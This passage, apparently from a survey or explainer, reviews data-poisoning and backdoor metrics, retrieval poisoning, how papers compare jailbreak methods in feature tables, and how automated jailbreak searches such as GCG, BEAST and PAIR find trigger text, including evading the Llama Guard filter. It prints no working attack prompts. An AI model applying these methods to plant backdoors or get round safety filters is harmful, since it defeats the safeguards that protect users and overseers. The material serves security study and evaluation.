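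These metrics are harder to apply when the model writes free text. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) trained a model to write peer reviews and planted a backdoor that makes it recommend "strong accept" when a paper contains the trigger. Successful attacks are easy to count, but clean performance is harder to measure because a paper has no single correct review. The study compared the model's reviews of untampered papers against GPT-4o and called this measure "utility preservation", so the clean performance it reports depends on the choice of GPT-4o. The poison rates ranged from 10% to 50%, far above those in the spam example.

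The poison rate an attack needs also depends as much on the attack as on the target. Among the attacks on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences to guide training, that Fendley and colleagues reviewed, one from 2023 needed to poison at least 5% of the data and another from 2024 needed as little as 1%. Souly and colleagues found that the required number of documents stays nearly constant, so a percentage may not be the right unit.

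The remaining metrics are clean label and stealthiness. An attack is clean-label if a person would agree with the label on every poisoned example. The spammer's attack isn't, because it labels spam as "legitimate". A clean-label version might add the phrase only to legitimate emails. Clean-label attacks are harder to detect but usually less effective. In one set of 2023 experiments, mislabelled examples reached a 90% success rate at a poison rate of 0.145%, while correctly labelled ones needed 1.5%, about ten times as many.

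Fendley and colleagues propose replacing the yes-or-no label with a count called "human label disagreement". Their printed formula adds 1 whenever the attacker's label matches a person's, so it counts agreements and would need to be reversed to match its name. They acknowledge that few papers could use the measure, because somebody would have to label the examples by hand.

### Several meanings of "stealthiness"

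Fendley and colleagues found that researchers call an attack stealthy for at least four reasons: the poisoned text is hard to detect, the attacker poisons only a little data, the labels are correct, or the model still performs well on clean inputs. An attack can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a spammer who adds a string of random characters to 50 emails poisons only a little data, but the string is obvious to anyone who opens one of the emails.

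The review gives three of these properties their own names (efficiency, clean label and clean performance) and uses "stealthiness" only for avoiding detection, which it divides into two kinds. Input stealthiness is how natural the poisoned texts are on average, by whatever measure of grammar or fluency the researcher chooses. Model stealthiness is how well the trained model passes a test for poisoning. One such test checks the model's internal representations of a dataset for the strong common pattern that poisoned examples can leave. An attack with a natural-sounding trigger might still fail this test. Because of this division, Fendley and colleagues count six metrics in one place and seven in another.

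The old usage persists in the review's own discussion of the literature, where the section on stealthiness again includes efficiency and clean labels. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* uses the term the same way for a different kind of attack, saying that its limit of one planted text per query improves "stealthiness". A table column headed "stealthiness" is therefore of little use unless the table explains what the term means.

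### One optimisation problem for two kinds of attack

Poisoning and attacks on finished models can look like separate subjects. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, wrote them as one problem:

find the x′ in Φ(x) that maximises A(x′, y, κ)

The attacker starts with an example x with label y, and may change it into any x′ in the permitted set Φ(x). The objective A measures how well x′ serves the attacker, given the attacker's knowledge κ, which can include the training data, the input features, the learning algorithm and the trained weights.

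For an attack at test time, A is the model's loss on the altered example:

maximise loss(y, x′, w), with x′ close to x

The weights w are fixed. Many automated jailbreaks have this form, but they replace "close to x" with a rule such as "add up to 20 tokens". Their loss measures how far the model is from a compliant answer, so the attacker minimises it.

For poisoning, the attacker wants to damage the model's performance on clean validation data:

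maximise loss(validation data, w\*), where w\* minimises loss(training data plus x′, w)

Training on data that includes x′ produces the weights w\*. The attacker's optimisation therefore contains a second one, because the victim's training has to be solved again for every x′ the attacker considers.

Take a "model" that consists of a single number, the average of its training data. Nine of the ten training values are 10, and the attacker supplies the tenth, x′. Training gives w\* = 9 + x′/10. If the attacker chooses 20, the model becomes 11, and each further increase of 1 moves it by 0.1. Demontis and colleagues obtain this rate of change, which a gradient-based poisoner needs, from the condition that the training loss is flat at its minimum:

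∂w/∂x = −(∇x ∇w loss) × (∇²w loss)⁻¹

With a squared-error loss, the first factor is −2 and the second is 1/20, which gives 0.1 as before. For a real model, the second factor is the inverse of a matrix with one row and one column per weight, so a model with a billion weights would need a matrix with 10¹⁸ entries. The derivation also assumes that training ends at a minimum that shifts smoothly as x′ changes. This is safer to assume for the simple classifiers of 2018 than for a large language model.

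The common form does have benefits. One search procedure, which repeatedly moves x′ in the direction that raises A and then back into the permitted set, covers both attacks. Demontis and colleagues also used the framework to derive a new poisoning attack on logistic regression, a simple classifier. And it let them explain transfer for both kinds of attack at once. Suppose the attacker builds x′ on a substitute model. If the change is small enough to treat the loss as a straight line, and one measures its size by ordinary distance, then

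loss increase on the target = (largest possible increase) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. At 60 degrees, the attack achieves half of what it would with full knowledge of the target. The largest possible increase depends on the size of the target's own gradient, so some targets are more vulnerable whichever substitute the attacker uses. For poisoning, the same reasoning applies with the validation loss in place of the loss on one example. Experiments on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces supported the analysis, but none of them involved a language model. The poisoning attacks were also meant to raise errors across the board. A backdoor has to leave clean performance alone, so it would need a different objective.

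The common form doesn't show that the poisoner's objective depends on a model that hasn't been trained yet. A jailbreaker can try a text on the target model, but a data poisoner must commit to a text before training begins and estimate the result, for instance by training a substitute model. Two attacks with the same entry under "objective" or "gradient-based" in a table could therefore differ enormously in how much computation it takes to evaluate one candidate text.

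### Which properties do jailbreaks share?

The table below sets the review's metrics, along with objective and access level, against their nearest equivalents for jailbreaks.

| Property | For poisoning | For jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | A function of the model after training | A function of the existing model |
| Access level | Knowledge of the data, training procedure or weights | Knowledge of weights, token probabilities or text output |
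| Attack success rate | Share of triggered inputs that produce the poison behaviour | Share of requests that get a forbidden answer |
| Input stealthiness | Naturalness of the poisoned text | Naturalness of the attack text, such as low perplexity |
| Clean performance | Performance without the trigger | None |
| Efficiency | Success relative to the share of training data poisoned | None |
| Persistence | Success after further training or a defence | None |
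| Clean label | Whether the labels are correct | None |
| Model stealthiness | Whether the model passes a test for poisoning | None |

The last five properties have no counterpart for jailbreaks because a jailbreak does not change the model. It uses no training data and implants nothing that later training could remove. The number of queries a jailbreak needs measures search effort, not a share of somebody's data. Trying an old jailbreak on an updated model is a test of transfer, because the updated model is a different model.

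Access level also describes poisoning attacks, and the NIST taxonomy applies the same scale, from white-box to black-box, to all attacks on generative models. For a jailbreaker, white-box access means having the weights of the model under attack. A data poisoner acts before the model's final weights exist, so the useful knowledge is of the training data and procedure. Two rows marked "white-box" may therefore describe attackers who know quite different things.

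A table that covers both poisoning attacks and jailbreaks should therefore list persistence as "not applicable" for a jailbreak rather than "no", which suggests a weakness. The exception is a backdoor that works as a jailbreak, where every row applies.

### Where does retrieval poisoning belong?

Fendley and colleagues define poisoning as an attack on training or fine-tuning. Their review covers methods that change a language model's weights, and excludes test-time attacks and attacks on the systems built around a model. Retrieval poisoning fails every one of these criteria, and the review discusses no such attack. However, the sheet they used to record each paper's traits lists "RAG" as a possible target, alongside pretraining and fine-tuning.

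Other publications have the same problem. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines poisoning as manipulating training data, then describes a "training-free" attack on a retrieval database under the same heading. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls retrieval poisoning "data poisoning" while explaining that the attacker doesn't need to modify the model's weights. The shared name is understandable, since both attacks involve planting bad documents. But it may lead readers to the wrong remedy, because retraining the model won't remove a passage planted in a retrieval database.

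Some sources class retrieval poisoning separately from training-data poisoning. MITRE has one entry for *Poison Training Data* and another for *RAG Poisoning*, which covers both false statements and planted instructions. *TRIS* (2026), a proposed defence, also separates the two, on the grounds that retrieval poisoning requires access only to the document collection.

The framework of Demontis and colleagues gives another reason for the separation. In ordinary retrieval poisoning, the retriever and the language model have already been trained, so the attacker's objective involves fixed weights. In that respect, retrieval poisoning is closer to a jailbreak than to training poisoning, even though the planted text stays in place and can affect many users.

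Most of these metrics, including success rate and access level, also apply to poisoning attacks on retrieval-augmented generation. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) defines access level only by the attacker's knowledge of the retriever, as *PoisonedRAG* did. Clean performance is measured by the quality of answers to questions that the attacker didn't target. The term "clean label" doesn't apply, because the documents have no labels.

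Efficiency is awkward to measure. In the experiment by Zou and colleagues, five planted texts among 2,681,468 clean ones give a poison rate of about 0.0002% per question. But the planted texts compete only with passages that resemble the question, so adding a million documents about gardening would lower the rate without affecting an attack on a question about opera. The number of planted texts per question is more informative.

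Some attacks belong to both classes. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by the first point at which the attacker intervenes. In 42 of its 64 attack papers, the attacker starts by planting content before retrieval. In one of these, the attacker also tampers with the retriever's fine-tuning so that a chosen trigger brings up the planted passages. Describing that attack requires both a poison rate for the retriever's training data and a count of the planted passages in the collection.

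## How is a feature comparison table built and read?

To build a feature table, someone has to choose the rows, choose the columns, decide what earns a "yes" and fill in the cells. Each step calls for judgement, and the people judging have usually just invented one of the attacks in the table. The table in *Adversarial Decoding* is a useful worked case because it exists in two versions. One is in a preprint of March 2025. Zhang and colleagues published the other in March 2026, with these entries:

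| Method | RAG poisoning | Evasion | Jailbreak | Access | Fast | Low perplexity | Readable | Initialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Decoding | yes | yes | yes | logits or black-box | yes | yes | yes | none |
| BEAST | see appendix | see appendix | weak models only | logits or black-box | yes | yes | no | none |
| PoisonedRAG | single query | no | no | black-box | no | yes | no | none |
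| Phantom | yes | no | no | white-box | no | no | no | none |
| BadRAG | retrieval only | no | no | white-box | no | no | no | none |
| GCG | no | no | yes | white-box | no | no | no | none |
| COLD | no | no | yes | white-box | no | yes | yes | none |
| AutoDAN-Zhu | no | no | yes | white-box | no | weak models only | weak models only | none |
| PAIR | no | no | yes | black-box | no | yes | yes | jailbreak strategies |
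| AutoDAN-Liu | no | no | yes | black-box | no | yes | yes | seed prompts |

"Evasion" means getting past Llama Guard, a filter model that labels requests as safe or unsafe. "Initialisation" is the hand-written material the search starts from. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) and Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) each introduced one of the two AutoDANs, in separate papers with the short title *AutoDAN*.

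### Choosing the rows

The rows are methods that generate attack text automatically, but the table doesn't include every such method. It omits a black-box attack from 2025, which Zhang and colleagues discuss in their text, that makes a RAG system refuse to answer a particular question. Shmatikov is one of the attack's inventors, so the omission is very unlikely to be an oversight. It does little to make Adversarial Decoding look better, since the omitted attack produces high-perplexity gibberish. But including the attack would have raised the number of black-box rivals from three to four, so the table is a poor guide to how common a property is.

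A row also describes only one version of a method. PoisonedRAG has a white-box and a black-box variant, but the table includes only the black-box one. BEAST, a jailbreak method that Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute*, has settings that trade speed against success and readability, which a one-word entry under "fast" can't show. On Vicuna-7B, a 2023 model, it succeeded on 66% of requests in ten seconds each and on 98% in 2.65 minutes each.

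### Choosing the columns

Three of the eight columns record what an attack can aim at, two record what the attacker needs, and three describe the speed of the search and the text it produces. Five of the nine rivals are purely jailbreak methods, so the choice of aim columns gives each of them two "no"s regardless of how well they work.

Columns for other aims would have favoured other methods. Sadasivan and colleagues also used BEAST to make chatbots give wrong answers and to improve membership inference (working out whether a text was in a model's training data). Zhu and colleagues used their method to extract hidden system prompts. Adversarial Decoding would have no result for any of these three aims.

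The published version keeps the preprint's ten rows and eight columns. Neither version has a column for the optimiser, for how a method handles conflicting objectives, or for the length of the attack text. The first two omissions matter most to a reader who wants to know why one method can serve several aims and another can't, because only the text explains any of this. A length column would probably have favoured the paper's own jailbreaks, which, according to the paper, need only a short template where an earlier method needed hundreds of tokens.

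### Deciding what counts as a yes

Zhang and colleagues don't define "fast". Their own method takes under two minutes per text on an A40 graphics processor and gets a "yes", while GCG gets a "no". *ECHO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) later timed GCG at 126 seconds per request, barely over two minutes, but on newer hardware and perhaps with different settings. The "no" could therefore still be right, but "fast" is hard to interpret without a time in seconds and the name of the machine.

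"Cheap" has the same problem in BEAST's table, which compares five jailbreak methods on whether they are efficient, cheap, readable and fully automated. The table marks AutoDAN-Liu as not cheap because it used GPT-4, which cost $10.25 for 50 requests. Some attackers would consider that cheap, at about 20 cents per request.

For readability, Zhang and colleagues do describe a test. They had GPT-4o rate each text from 0 to 5 and rejected anything below 2, a cut-off that 97% of ordinary passages in a standard collection met. The filter rejected the following shares of attack texts:

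| Aim | Adversarial Decoding | BEAST |
|---|---|---|
| RAG poisoning | 0.0% | 81.8% |
| Jailbreak | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| Evasion | 15.0% | 60.0% |

These results support the claim that Adversarial Decoding's text is more readable than BEAST's. A different test in the preprint also favoured Adversarial Decoding. It set the filter to catch 80% of the attack texts and counted how many ordinary texts the filter rejected by mistake. But the table gives BEAST a plain "no", even though 55% of its jailbreak texts passed the published test.

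The cut-off also matters. Adversarial Decoding's search stops rewarding readability above a certain score. In a separate check, texts written to match that score got an average of 2.10 from GPT-4o and 3.92 from three human raters. With a cut-off of 3, GPT-4o might well have rejected much of Adversarial Decoding's output. It would also have rejected more of the ordinary documents, which is a good reason not to set the cut-off there.

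The BEAST paper's table gives BEAST a tick for readability, whereas Zhang and colleagues give it a "no". They disagree mostly about what "readable" means. Sadasivan and colleagues count BEAST's text as readable because the method draws each token from those to which the model assigns high probability. That meaning is closer to the "low perplexity" column in Zhang and colleagues' table, where BEAST has a "yes". Zhang and colleagues object that probable text can still be unnatural, and their examples from BEAST repeat a brand name until the sentences become incoherent.

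Comparing tables shows how much a threshold can change an entry. Here are four facts about which the inventors of BEAST, Adversarial Decoding and ECHO largely agree, with the entries that each fact produced:

| Fact | Sadasivan and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Liu starts from hand-written prompts | Fully automated: yes | Initialisation: seed prompts | Works without a template: no |
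| PAIR relies on hand-written instructions | Fully automated: yes | Initialisation: jailbreak strategies | Works without a template: no |
| AutoDAN-Liu doesn't use gradients | No column | Access: black-box | Works without gradients: yes |
| BEAST picks probable tokens | Readable: yes | Low perplexity: yes; readable: no | No row |

Sadasivan and colleagues explain in footnotes that they counted AutoDAN-Liu and PAIR as fully automated despite the manual work involved. This was generous, because a stricter rule would have made BEAST look better. It also means that all four rivals have a tick in that column, so the column doesn't distinguish among them.

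### Filling in the cells

The person filling in a cell can take the answer from the original paper or run a new test. Zhang and colleagues did both. Their readability test covers only BEAST and their own method, so the other eight readability entries have some other basis. The "no" for PoisonedRAG's readability is puzzling, because they also write that PoisonedRAG generates its documents with a language model, and language models usually write readable prose.

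The evasion column has the same gap. Eight of the rivals have a "no", but Zhang and colleagues report no attempt to get any of those eight past Llama Guard. BEAST's inventors had not tried it on Llama Guard or on retrieval poisoning, but when Zhang and colleagues adapted it to both, it did roughly as well as their own method or better. They still entered "see appendix" instead of "yes", arguing that BEAST's text is too easy to filter out. Readability already has its own column, so the same fault counts against BEAST three times. Without the extra experiment, BEAST would presumably have had two more "no"s, so some of the "no"s in other rows may mean only that nobody has adapted the method.

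Some cells are based on an argument instead of a test. For example, PAIR has a language model write and refine jailbreak prompts. Zhang and colleagues argue that this doesn't work for RAG poisoning, because a document's embedding must also be similar to many queries at once. A "no" with a reason like this is more informative than one that only means the original paper didn't mention the feature.

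It can also be unclear whether a cell describes the original method or a later, improved version. According to the table, BEAST jailbreaks only weak models, and the text adds that it fails against Llama 2 and 3. Yet when Zhang and colleagues ran BEAST, it succeeded on 64.5% of requests to Llama 3.1, a 2024 model. They had found that placing the request in a template first makes such models easier to jailbreak, so they may have used a template with BEAST too. If so, the cell describes the original BEAST and the 64.5% describes an improved version.

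The "retrieval only" entry for BadRAG may be inconsistent with the entry for Adversarial Decoding. Zhang and colleagues explain that BadRAG optimises text to be retrieved, but that people write the documents that influence the model's answer. In their own biased-opinion attack, a fixed sentence influences the answer, and Adversarial Decoding generates the rest of the document so that it will be retrieved. Yet their own row has an unqualified "yes". They can reply that each of their documents works at both stages, but by their own description the two methods are more alike than the entries suggest.

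The clearest error is a contradiction between Zhang and colleagues' text and their table about the two AutoDANs. In the text, they describe AutoDAN-Liu as a white-box method that uses gradients, and AutoDAN-Zhu as one that relies on another language model to write its prompts. In the table, they label AutoDAN-Zhu white-box and AutoDAN-Liu black-box.

The original papers settle the matter. Zhu and colleagues build their attack text from scratch, one token at a time, and use gradients to pick the candidates for each position. This agrees with the table ("white-box", no initialisation) and contradicts the text. Liu and colleagues start from a hand-written jailbreak prompt, have a language model reword it into many variants, and improve these with a genetic algorithm. That agrees with "seed prompts" in the table. But the algorithm scores each variant by

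score = log p(compliant opening | variant and request)

and computing this requires the target model's token probabilities. AutoDAN-Liu therefore doesn't need gradients, as the text has it, but it needs more than the text output that "black-box" implies. The right entry is "logits", which is also how Wu and colleagues classify it. The mistake is easy to make because some researchers call any method without gradients black-box. Sadasivan and colleagues use the word that way for this very method.

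The 2026 version corrects neither the text nor the table, but it does change the access entries for Adversarial Decoding and BEAST from "logits" in the preprint to "logits or blackbox". The caption explains that both need logits for jailbreaks and evasion but only black-box access for RAG poisoning.

### The dominance test

In a dominance test, one attack dominates another if it is at least as good in every column and better in at least one. The test requires deciding which values are better in each column, but not how much each column matters. Counting the "yes" entries in each row, by contrast, treats all properties as equally valuable. Here, "yes" ranks above a qualified yes, which ranks above "no". Needing less access is better than needing more, and starting from nothing is better than starting from hand-written prompts.

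Based on the preprint's entries, Adversarial Decoding dominates six of its nine rivals: BEAST, Phantom, BadRAG, GCG, COLD and AutoDAN-Zhu. It doesn't dominate PoisonedRAG, PAIR or AutoDAN-Liu, because it needs logits and the table lists those three as black-box. They don't dominate it either, so the test doesn't rank it against any of the three.

How well do the three exceptions hold up?

AutoDAN-Liu's only advantage over Adversarial Decoding in the table comes from an incorrect access entry. With that entry corrected to "logits", the two methods tie on access, jailbreaking, perplexity and readability, and Adversarial Decoding does better in every other column. The correction would therefore have strengthened the case for Adversarial Decoding.

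PoisonedRAG's row is harder to judge because "black-box" means something different there than in Adversarial Decoding's row. PoisonedRAG only poisons retrieval, and the published table lists both attacks as black-box for that aim. Adversarial Decoding therefore appears to tie on access, perplexity and initialisation, and to win on RAG poisoning itself, speed and readability. But it has to send candidate texts to the retriever's encoder and use the embeddings that come back, whereas PoisonedRAG's black-box attacker can't query the retriever. On a finer scale of access, PoisonedRAG needs less, so Adversarial Decoding doesn't dominate it.

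Someone who can only exchange text with a commercial chatbot can run PAIR on it directly. To jailbreak the same chatbot with Adversarial Decoding, they would have to build the attack text using another model and hope it also works on the chatbot.

### Columns that move together

ECHO, a jailbreak method from October 2026, comes with a larger table. It has 21 rows, including ECHO's own, and six columns. A method earns a tick for each thing it can do without:

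- the target's gradients
- the target's logits
- another language model that writes the prompts
- a ready-made jailbreak template
- a fixed opening that the target's reply should have
- a conversation of several turns

Only ECHO has all six ticks, so it dominates every other row. This is a stronger result than Adversarial Decoding's, but the columns are far from independent. Of the 20 other methods, 12 need a fixed opening, ten of those 12 also need logits, and eight of those ten also need gradients. The requirements overlap because a method such as GCG uses gradients to make a chosen opening more probable, and so loses three ticks for one design decision. Eight rows, from GCG to its latest descendants, have identical entries.

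Deleting columns shows which ones the claim that ECHO is unique depends on. Three are enough to keep it unique: no prompt-writing model, no template, and any one of the three overlapping columns. Four handcrafted attacks tie with ECHO if the template column isّ removed, and two other methods tie with it if the column for prompt-writing models is removed.

Wu and colleagues also had to decide whether ECHO qualified for the last column. During its search, ECHO uses a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, called HarmSig, to score every reply. They trained HarmSig on about 25,000 replies that three larger models had scored. They state in the caption that HarmSig "does not count" because it scores replies and doesn't write prompts. This fits their definition, and they are open about it, but ECHO would have received a cross if the column had been headed "no auxiliary model".

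The table has no column for the number of queries either. ECHO sends the target an average of 877 queries per request, which Wu and colleagues list as a limitation because it makes attacks on commercial services costly.

A perfect row also becomes easier to achieve as columns multiply. Suppose that each of n rivals has a chance p of a tick in each of k columns, independently of the others. Then

probability that no rival has every tick = (1 − pᵏ)ⁿ

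If a coin toss decided each entry for 20 rival methods, the chance that no rival would have a tick in every column is 7% with three columns and 73% with six. Real entries aren't coin tosses, so these figures don't apply to ECHO itself, but they show why being the only method with a tick in every column is less impressive in a wide table than in a narrow one.

### What such tables are good for

Feature tables are still useful because they show what a new method adds and who could use an attack. In the Adversarial Decoding table, only Adversarial Decoding has a "yes" for both RAG poisoning and jailbreaking. An operator whose service returns only text can see from ECHO's table that ten of the 20 rival methods need information the service doesn't provide, although an attacker might still create the text using another model. A method's access requirements follow from its design, so unlike its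 success rate, they don't change with the judge or the target model. Explicit entries are also easy to check, and checking them reveals the AutoDAN error.

In *ContextualJailbreak* (May 2026), Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues compare their jailbreak method with 12 earlier ones on five properties. They ask readers to treat the table as a "capability profile, not as an absolute ranking", and explain that a cross under "multi-turn" doesn't make a method weaker. The caption defines every column, and a third mark shows partial support.

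In the table, "multi-turn" means that the attack makes several calls to the target, and "single-shot delivery" means that it makes one. Every method with a tick in one of these columns has a cross in the other, so no method could have a tick in every column. Before the dominance test can be applied, someone has to decide which of the two features is better, and that depends on the user. A tester who pays for each call might prefer one call, while a researcher studying long conversations might prefer several.

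Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues still claim to be the only ones who combine single-shot delivery with a search over the whole conversation, graded harm scores, and a small set of named ways to rework the conversation. In the table, their closest rival, ASJA, differs on these properties only in having a partial mark for graded scores. However, they write in the text that ASJA lacks a small set of ways to rework the conversation, although it has a tick for this in the table. If the text is right, their claim is safer than the table suggests. As with the two AutoDANs, the error worked against the people who made it, so carelessness is a more likely explanation than bias.

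### Rules for reading a feature table

- Find out who chose the columns. If the inventors of one attack did, look for a column in which their own attack doesn't come first. The Adversarial Decoding table has one, for access, and ECHO's has none. Then think of a property that matters for the decision at hand, such as the number of queries, and check whether it has a column at all.
- Ask what a "yes" required. A good answer gives a test, a cut-off and the rows that took the test. Where there is no answer, the entry is the inventors' opinion.
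- Read "no" as "no evidence" until the text supplies a result or a reason. People who build tables could prevent much of this confusion by using separate marks for "failed a test", "impossible by design", "untested" and "not applicable".
- Check whether the columns are independent. If two of them always agree, or always disagree, count them as one. Then delete the columns one at a time and see whether the headline claim survives.
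- Before relying on a single cell, look it up in the paper that introduced the attack. Wu and colleagues had two people check 200 of ECHO's results independently, but they describe no such check for the 126 entries in their table.

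## How do attacks search for the text they use?

Feature tables show what an attack can do and what it needs, but rarely how it finds its text. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, brought 17 published search procedures into one software library. This was possible because all 17 work on the same problem:

find the trigger t in T that minimises Σ loss( model(pᵢ + t + sᵢ), yᵢ )

The trigger is the text the attacker is looking for, and T is the set of allowed triggers, such as all strings of 20 tokens. In the i-th input, pᵢ is the fixed text before the trigger and sᵢ is the fixed text after it. Either can be empty. The result the attacker wants from that input is yᵢ. In a jailbreak, pᵢ is a request, sᵢ is empty and yᵢ is the opening of a compliant answer. In retrieval poisoning, pᵢ can be a false passage and yᵢ an embedding typical of the targeted questions. The sum runs over all the inputs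 that one trigger has to work for, so including more inputs pushes the search towards universality.

For jailbreaks, the usual loss is the one that Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used for GCG:

loss = −Σ log p(target token k | input and earlier target tokens)

The search targets only the opening of an answer. Targeting a complete answer would limit the search to one wording when many would work, and the resulting trigger would fit only one request. Targeting just the first word would be too loose, because a trigger could produce that word by changing the subject.

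### Why tokens are hard to search

Someone attacking an image classifier can make each pixel slightly brighter or darker, using the gradient to choose which. In text, an attacker can only replace a token with a different one, and the loss may then jump in either direction.

There are too many possible triggers to test them all. Llama 2, a model from 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁹⁰ different triggers of 20 tokens. Even testing every possible one-token change to a trigger would take 640,000 runs of the model for each step of the search. When Zou and colleagues began their work, other researchers had reported that they couldn't produce reliable attacks on language models by automatic search.

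A search over tokens can end on a sequence that the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, would never produce. If the attacker writes that sequence out as text, the target's software may split it into different tokens, and the attack may fail. Some optimisers therefore discard such sequences during the search.

### Gradient-guided swaps

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a cheap way to rank all the single changes at once. They were attacking a news classifier that read text character by character. One forward pass through the model gave them the loss, and one backward pass gave the gradient at every position. From these they could estimate the effect of any swap:

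estimated change in loss = gradient · (new embedding − old embedding)

As a toy example, suppose a model represents each word by two numbers, one for how outdoorsy it is and one for how much it has to do with food, and represents a text by adding up each of these numbers across its words. The goal is to find the two-word text closest to "picnic", which is at (3, 3), and the loss is the squared distance. The vocabulary is "tax" (0, 0), "lamp" (1, 0), "park" (3, 0), "sandwich" (0, 3) and "barbecue" (4, 5).

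The search starts from "tax lamp", which is at (1, 0) and has a loss of 2² + 3² = 13. At both positions, the gradient is twice the difference between the text and the target, or (−4, −6). The six most promising swaps are as follows.

| Swap | Estimated change | True change | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| tax → barbecue | −46 | −5 | 8 |
| lamp → barbecue | −42 | −8 | 5 |
| tax → sandwich | −18 | −9 | 4 |
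| lamp → sandwich | −14 | −4 | 9 |
| tax → park | −12 | −3 | 10 |
| lamp → park | −8 | −4 | 9 |

The estimates assume that the loss keeps falling in a straight line, so they are badly wrong for big jumps. An estimate of −46 cannot be right when the loss is only 13. HotFlip relies on the estimates, so it selects "barbecue lamp" and ends with a loss of 8.

GCG uses the estimates only to shortlist the most promising replacements at every position. It then computes the true loss for a random sample of them and makes the swap with the lowest loss. If it shortlisted two per position and tested all four, it would choose "sandwich lamp", with a loss of 4. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, also tests its candidates, but it picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there. If it picked the second position, its best possible result would be "tax barbecue", with a loss of 5.

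That small difference had a large effect in 2023 experiments on Vicuna, in which Zou and colleagues tried to make the model reproduce 100 given strings exactly. GCG succeeded on 88 of them and AutoPrompt on 25, although both tested the same number of candidates per step.

*TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) aims to fix a weakness in GCG's shortlist. GCG's estimate multiplies the length of a jump by how well it points in the right direction, so a long jump at a poor angle can outrank a short one that points exactly the right way. In the next step of the toy problem, "sandwich lamp" needs to move only along the outdoor axis. Replacing "lamp" with "park" does this and gets an estimate of −8, but "barbecue" gets a better estimate, −12, even though it also moves the text towards food. GCG would still choose "park" because it checks the true losses, and would finish with "sandwich park"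 and a loss of 0. With a vocabulary of 32,000, however, long jumps at poor angles can fill the shortlist and exclude better candidates. TAO-Attack therefore filters candidates by angle before it considers their length.

### Blending tokens

Continuous relaxation avoids swapping tokens by treating each position as a blend of tokens, such as 60% of one and 40% of another, and adjusting the percentages with ordinary gradient descent. The attacker needs both the model's weights and a way to feed it blended embeddings, which can't be entered through a chat window.

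The final step, turning the blends into real tokens, is the difficult one. In the toy problem, a first word that is 60% "barbecue" and 40% "tax" plus a second that is 60% "lamp" and 40% "tax" gives exactly (3, 3). Rounding each blend to its largest component gives "barbecue lamp" and a loss of 8. Methods differ mainly in how they handle this step. PEZ rounds to real tokens at every step, GBDA learns probabilities and draws tokens from them, and ADC gradually forces each blend towards a single token. In the 2023 test on Vicuna, neither PEZ nor GBDA reproduced any of the strings.

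### Searching by score alone

Random search changes a few tokens at random, computes the loss and keeps the change if the loss improves. A genetic algorithm also combines parts of the better candidates. Neither method needs gradients, only a score for each candidate. The standard jailbreak loss is computed from the target's token probabilities, but any numerical score works, such as a judge's rating or the similarity of two embeddings.

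A search can work even without a numerical score. In *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) ran a random search on models that return only text by asking the target to compare two candidates. When they asked a vision model for a confidence from 1 to 100, it nearly always answered 0, 5 or 95, which is too coarse to show small improvements. Comparisons between two inputs were much more reliable. The search averaged between 5 and 450 queries, depending on the task. Larger models tended to make better comparisons, which made them easier to attack this way.

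### Growing a text with beam search

Beam search builds the trigger from left to right. BEAST, by Sadasivan and colleagues, takes candidate next tokens from the target model and uses the loss to choose which texts to keep.

In the toy problem, suppose the beam holds two texts, "a park" and "a sandwich", and "a" counts as (0, 0). A language model suggests two likely continuations for each text. It suggests "bench" (2, 0) and "café" (0, 2) for "a park", and "shop" (1, 0) and "lunch" (0, 1) for "a sandwich".

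| Candidate | Position | Loss | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a park café | (3, 2) | 1 | yes |
| a sandwich shop | (1, 3) | 4 | yes |
| a sandwich lunch | (0, 4) | 10 | no |
| a park bench | (5, 0) | 13 | no |

BEAST never tried "A park sandwich", which would have scored a perfect 0, because "sandwich" is an unlikely word after "a park". BEAST also can't change earlier words, and it stops when the text reaches its full length, even if there is computing time left.

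### Language models that write the attack

In PAIR, the model that writes the prompts bases each new attempt on the target's answer to the last one. TAP, a related method, develops several attempts in parallel and drops the unpromising ones before sending them to the target. Ben-Tov and Sharif point out that such methods usually suit one task and can find only texts that the writing model would produce.

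All the methods so far start each new search from scratch. *White-to-Black* (2019) criticised HotFlip for learning nothing from one example to the next, and trained a neural network on HotFlip's results to produce similar changes directly. More recently, AmpleGCG applied the same idea by learning from triggers that had already succeeded, and AdvPrompter by training a model to write natural-sounding ones. The training takes a lot of computation, but each further attack then takes very little.

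| Family | What it needs from the target | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided swaps | Weights | HotFlip, AutoPrompt, GCG |
| Continuous relaxation | Weights, and a way to feed in blends | GBDA, PEZ, ADC |
| Score-only search | Any output that yields a score, usually token probabilities | Random search, genetic algorithms |
| Beam search | Token probabilities | BEAST |
| Language model as writer | Text | PAIR, TAP |
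| Trained attacker | Depends on the training; often nothing afterwards | AmpleGCG, AdvPrompter |

### Fourteen optimisers on equal terms

Most papers that introduce a new optimiser give evidence that it beats GCG, but each uses its own models, budgets and extras. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 optimisers while holding everything else fixed. They left out the last two families in the table, which don't search over tokens directly.

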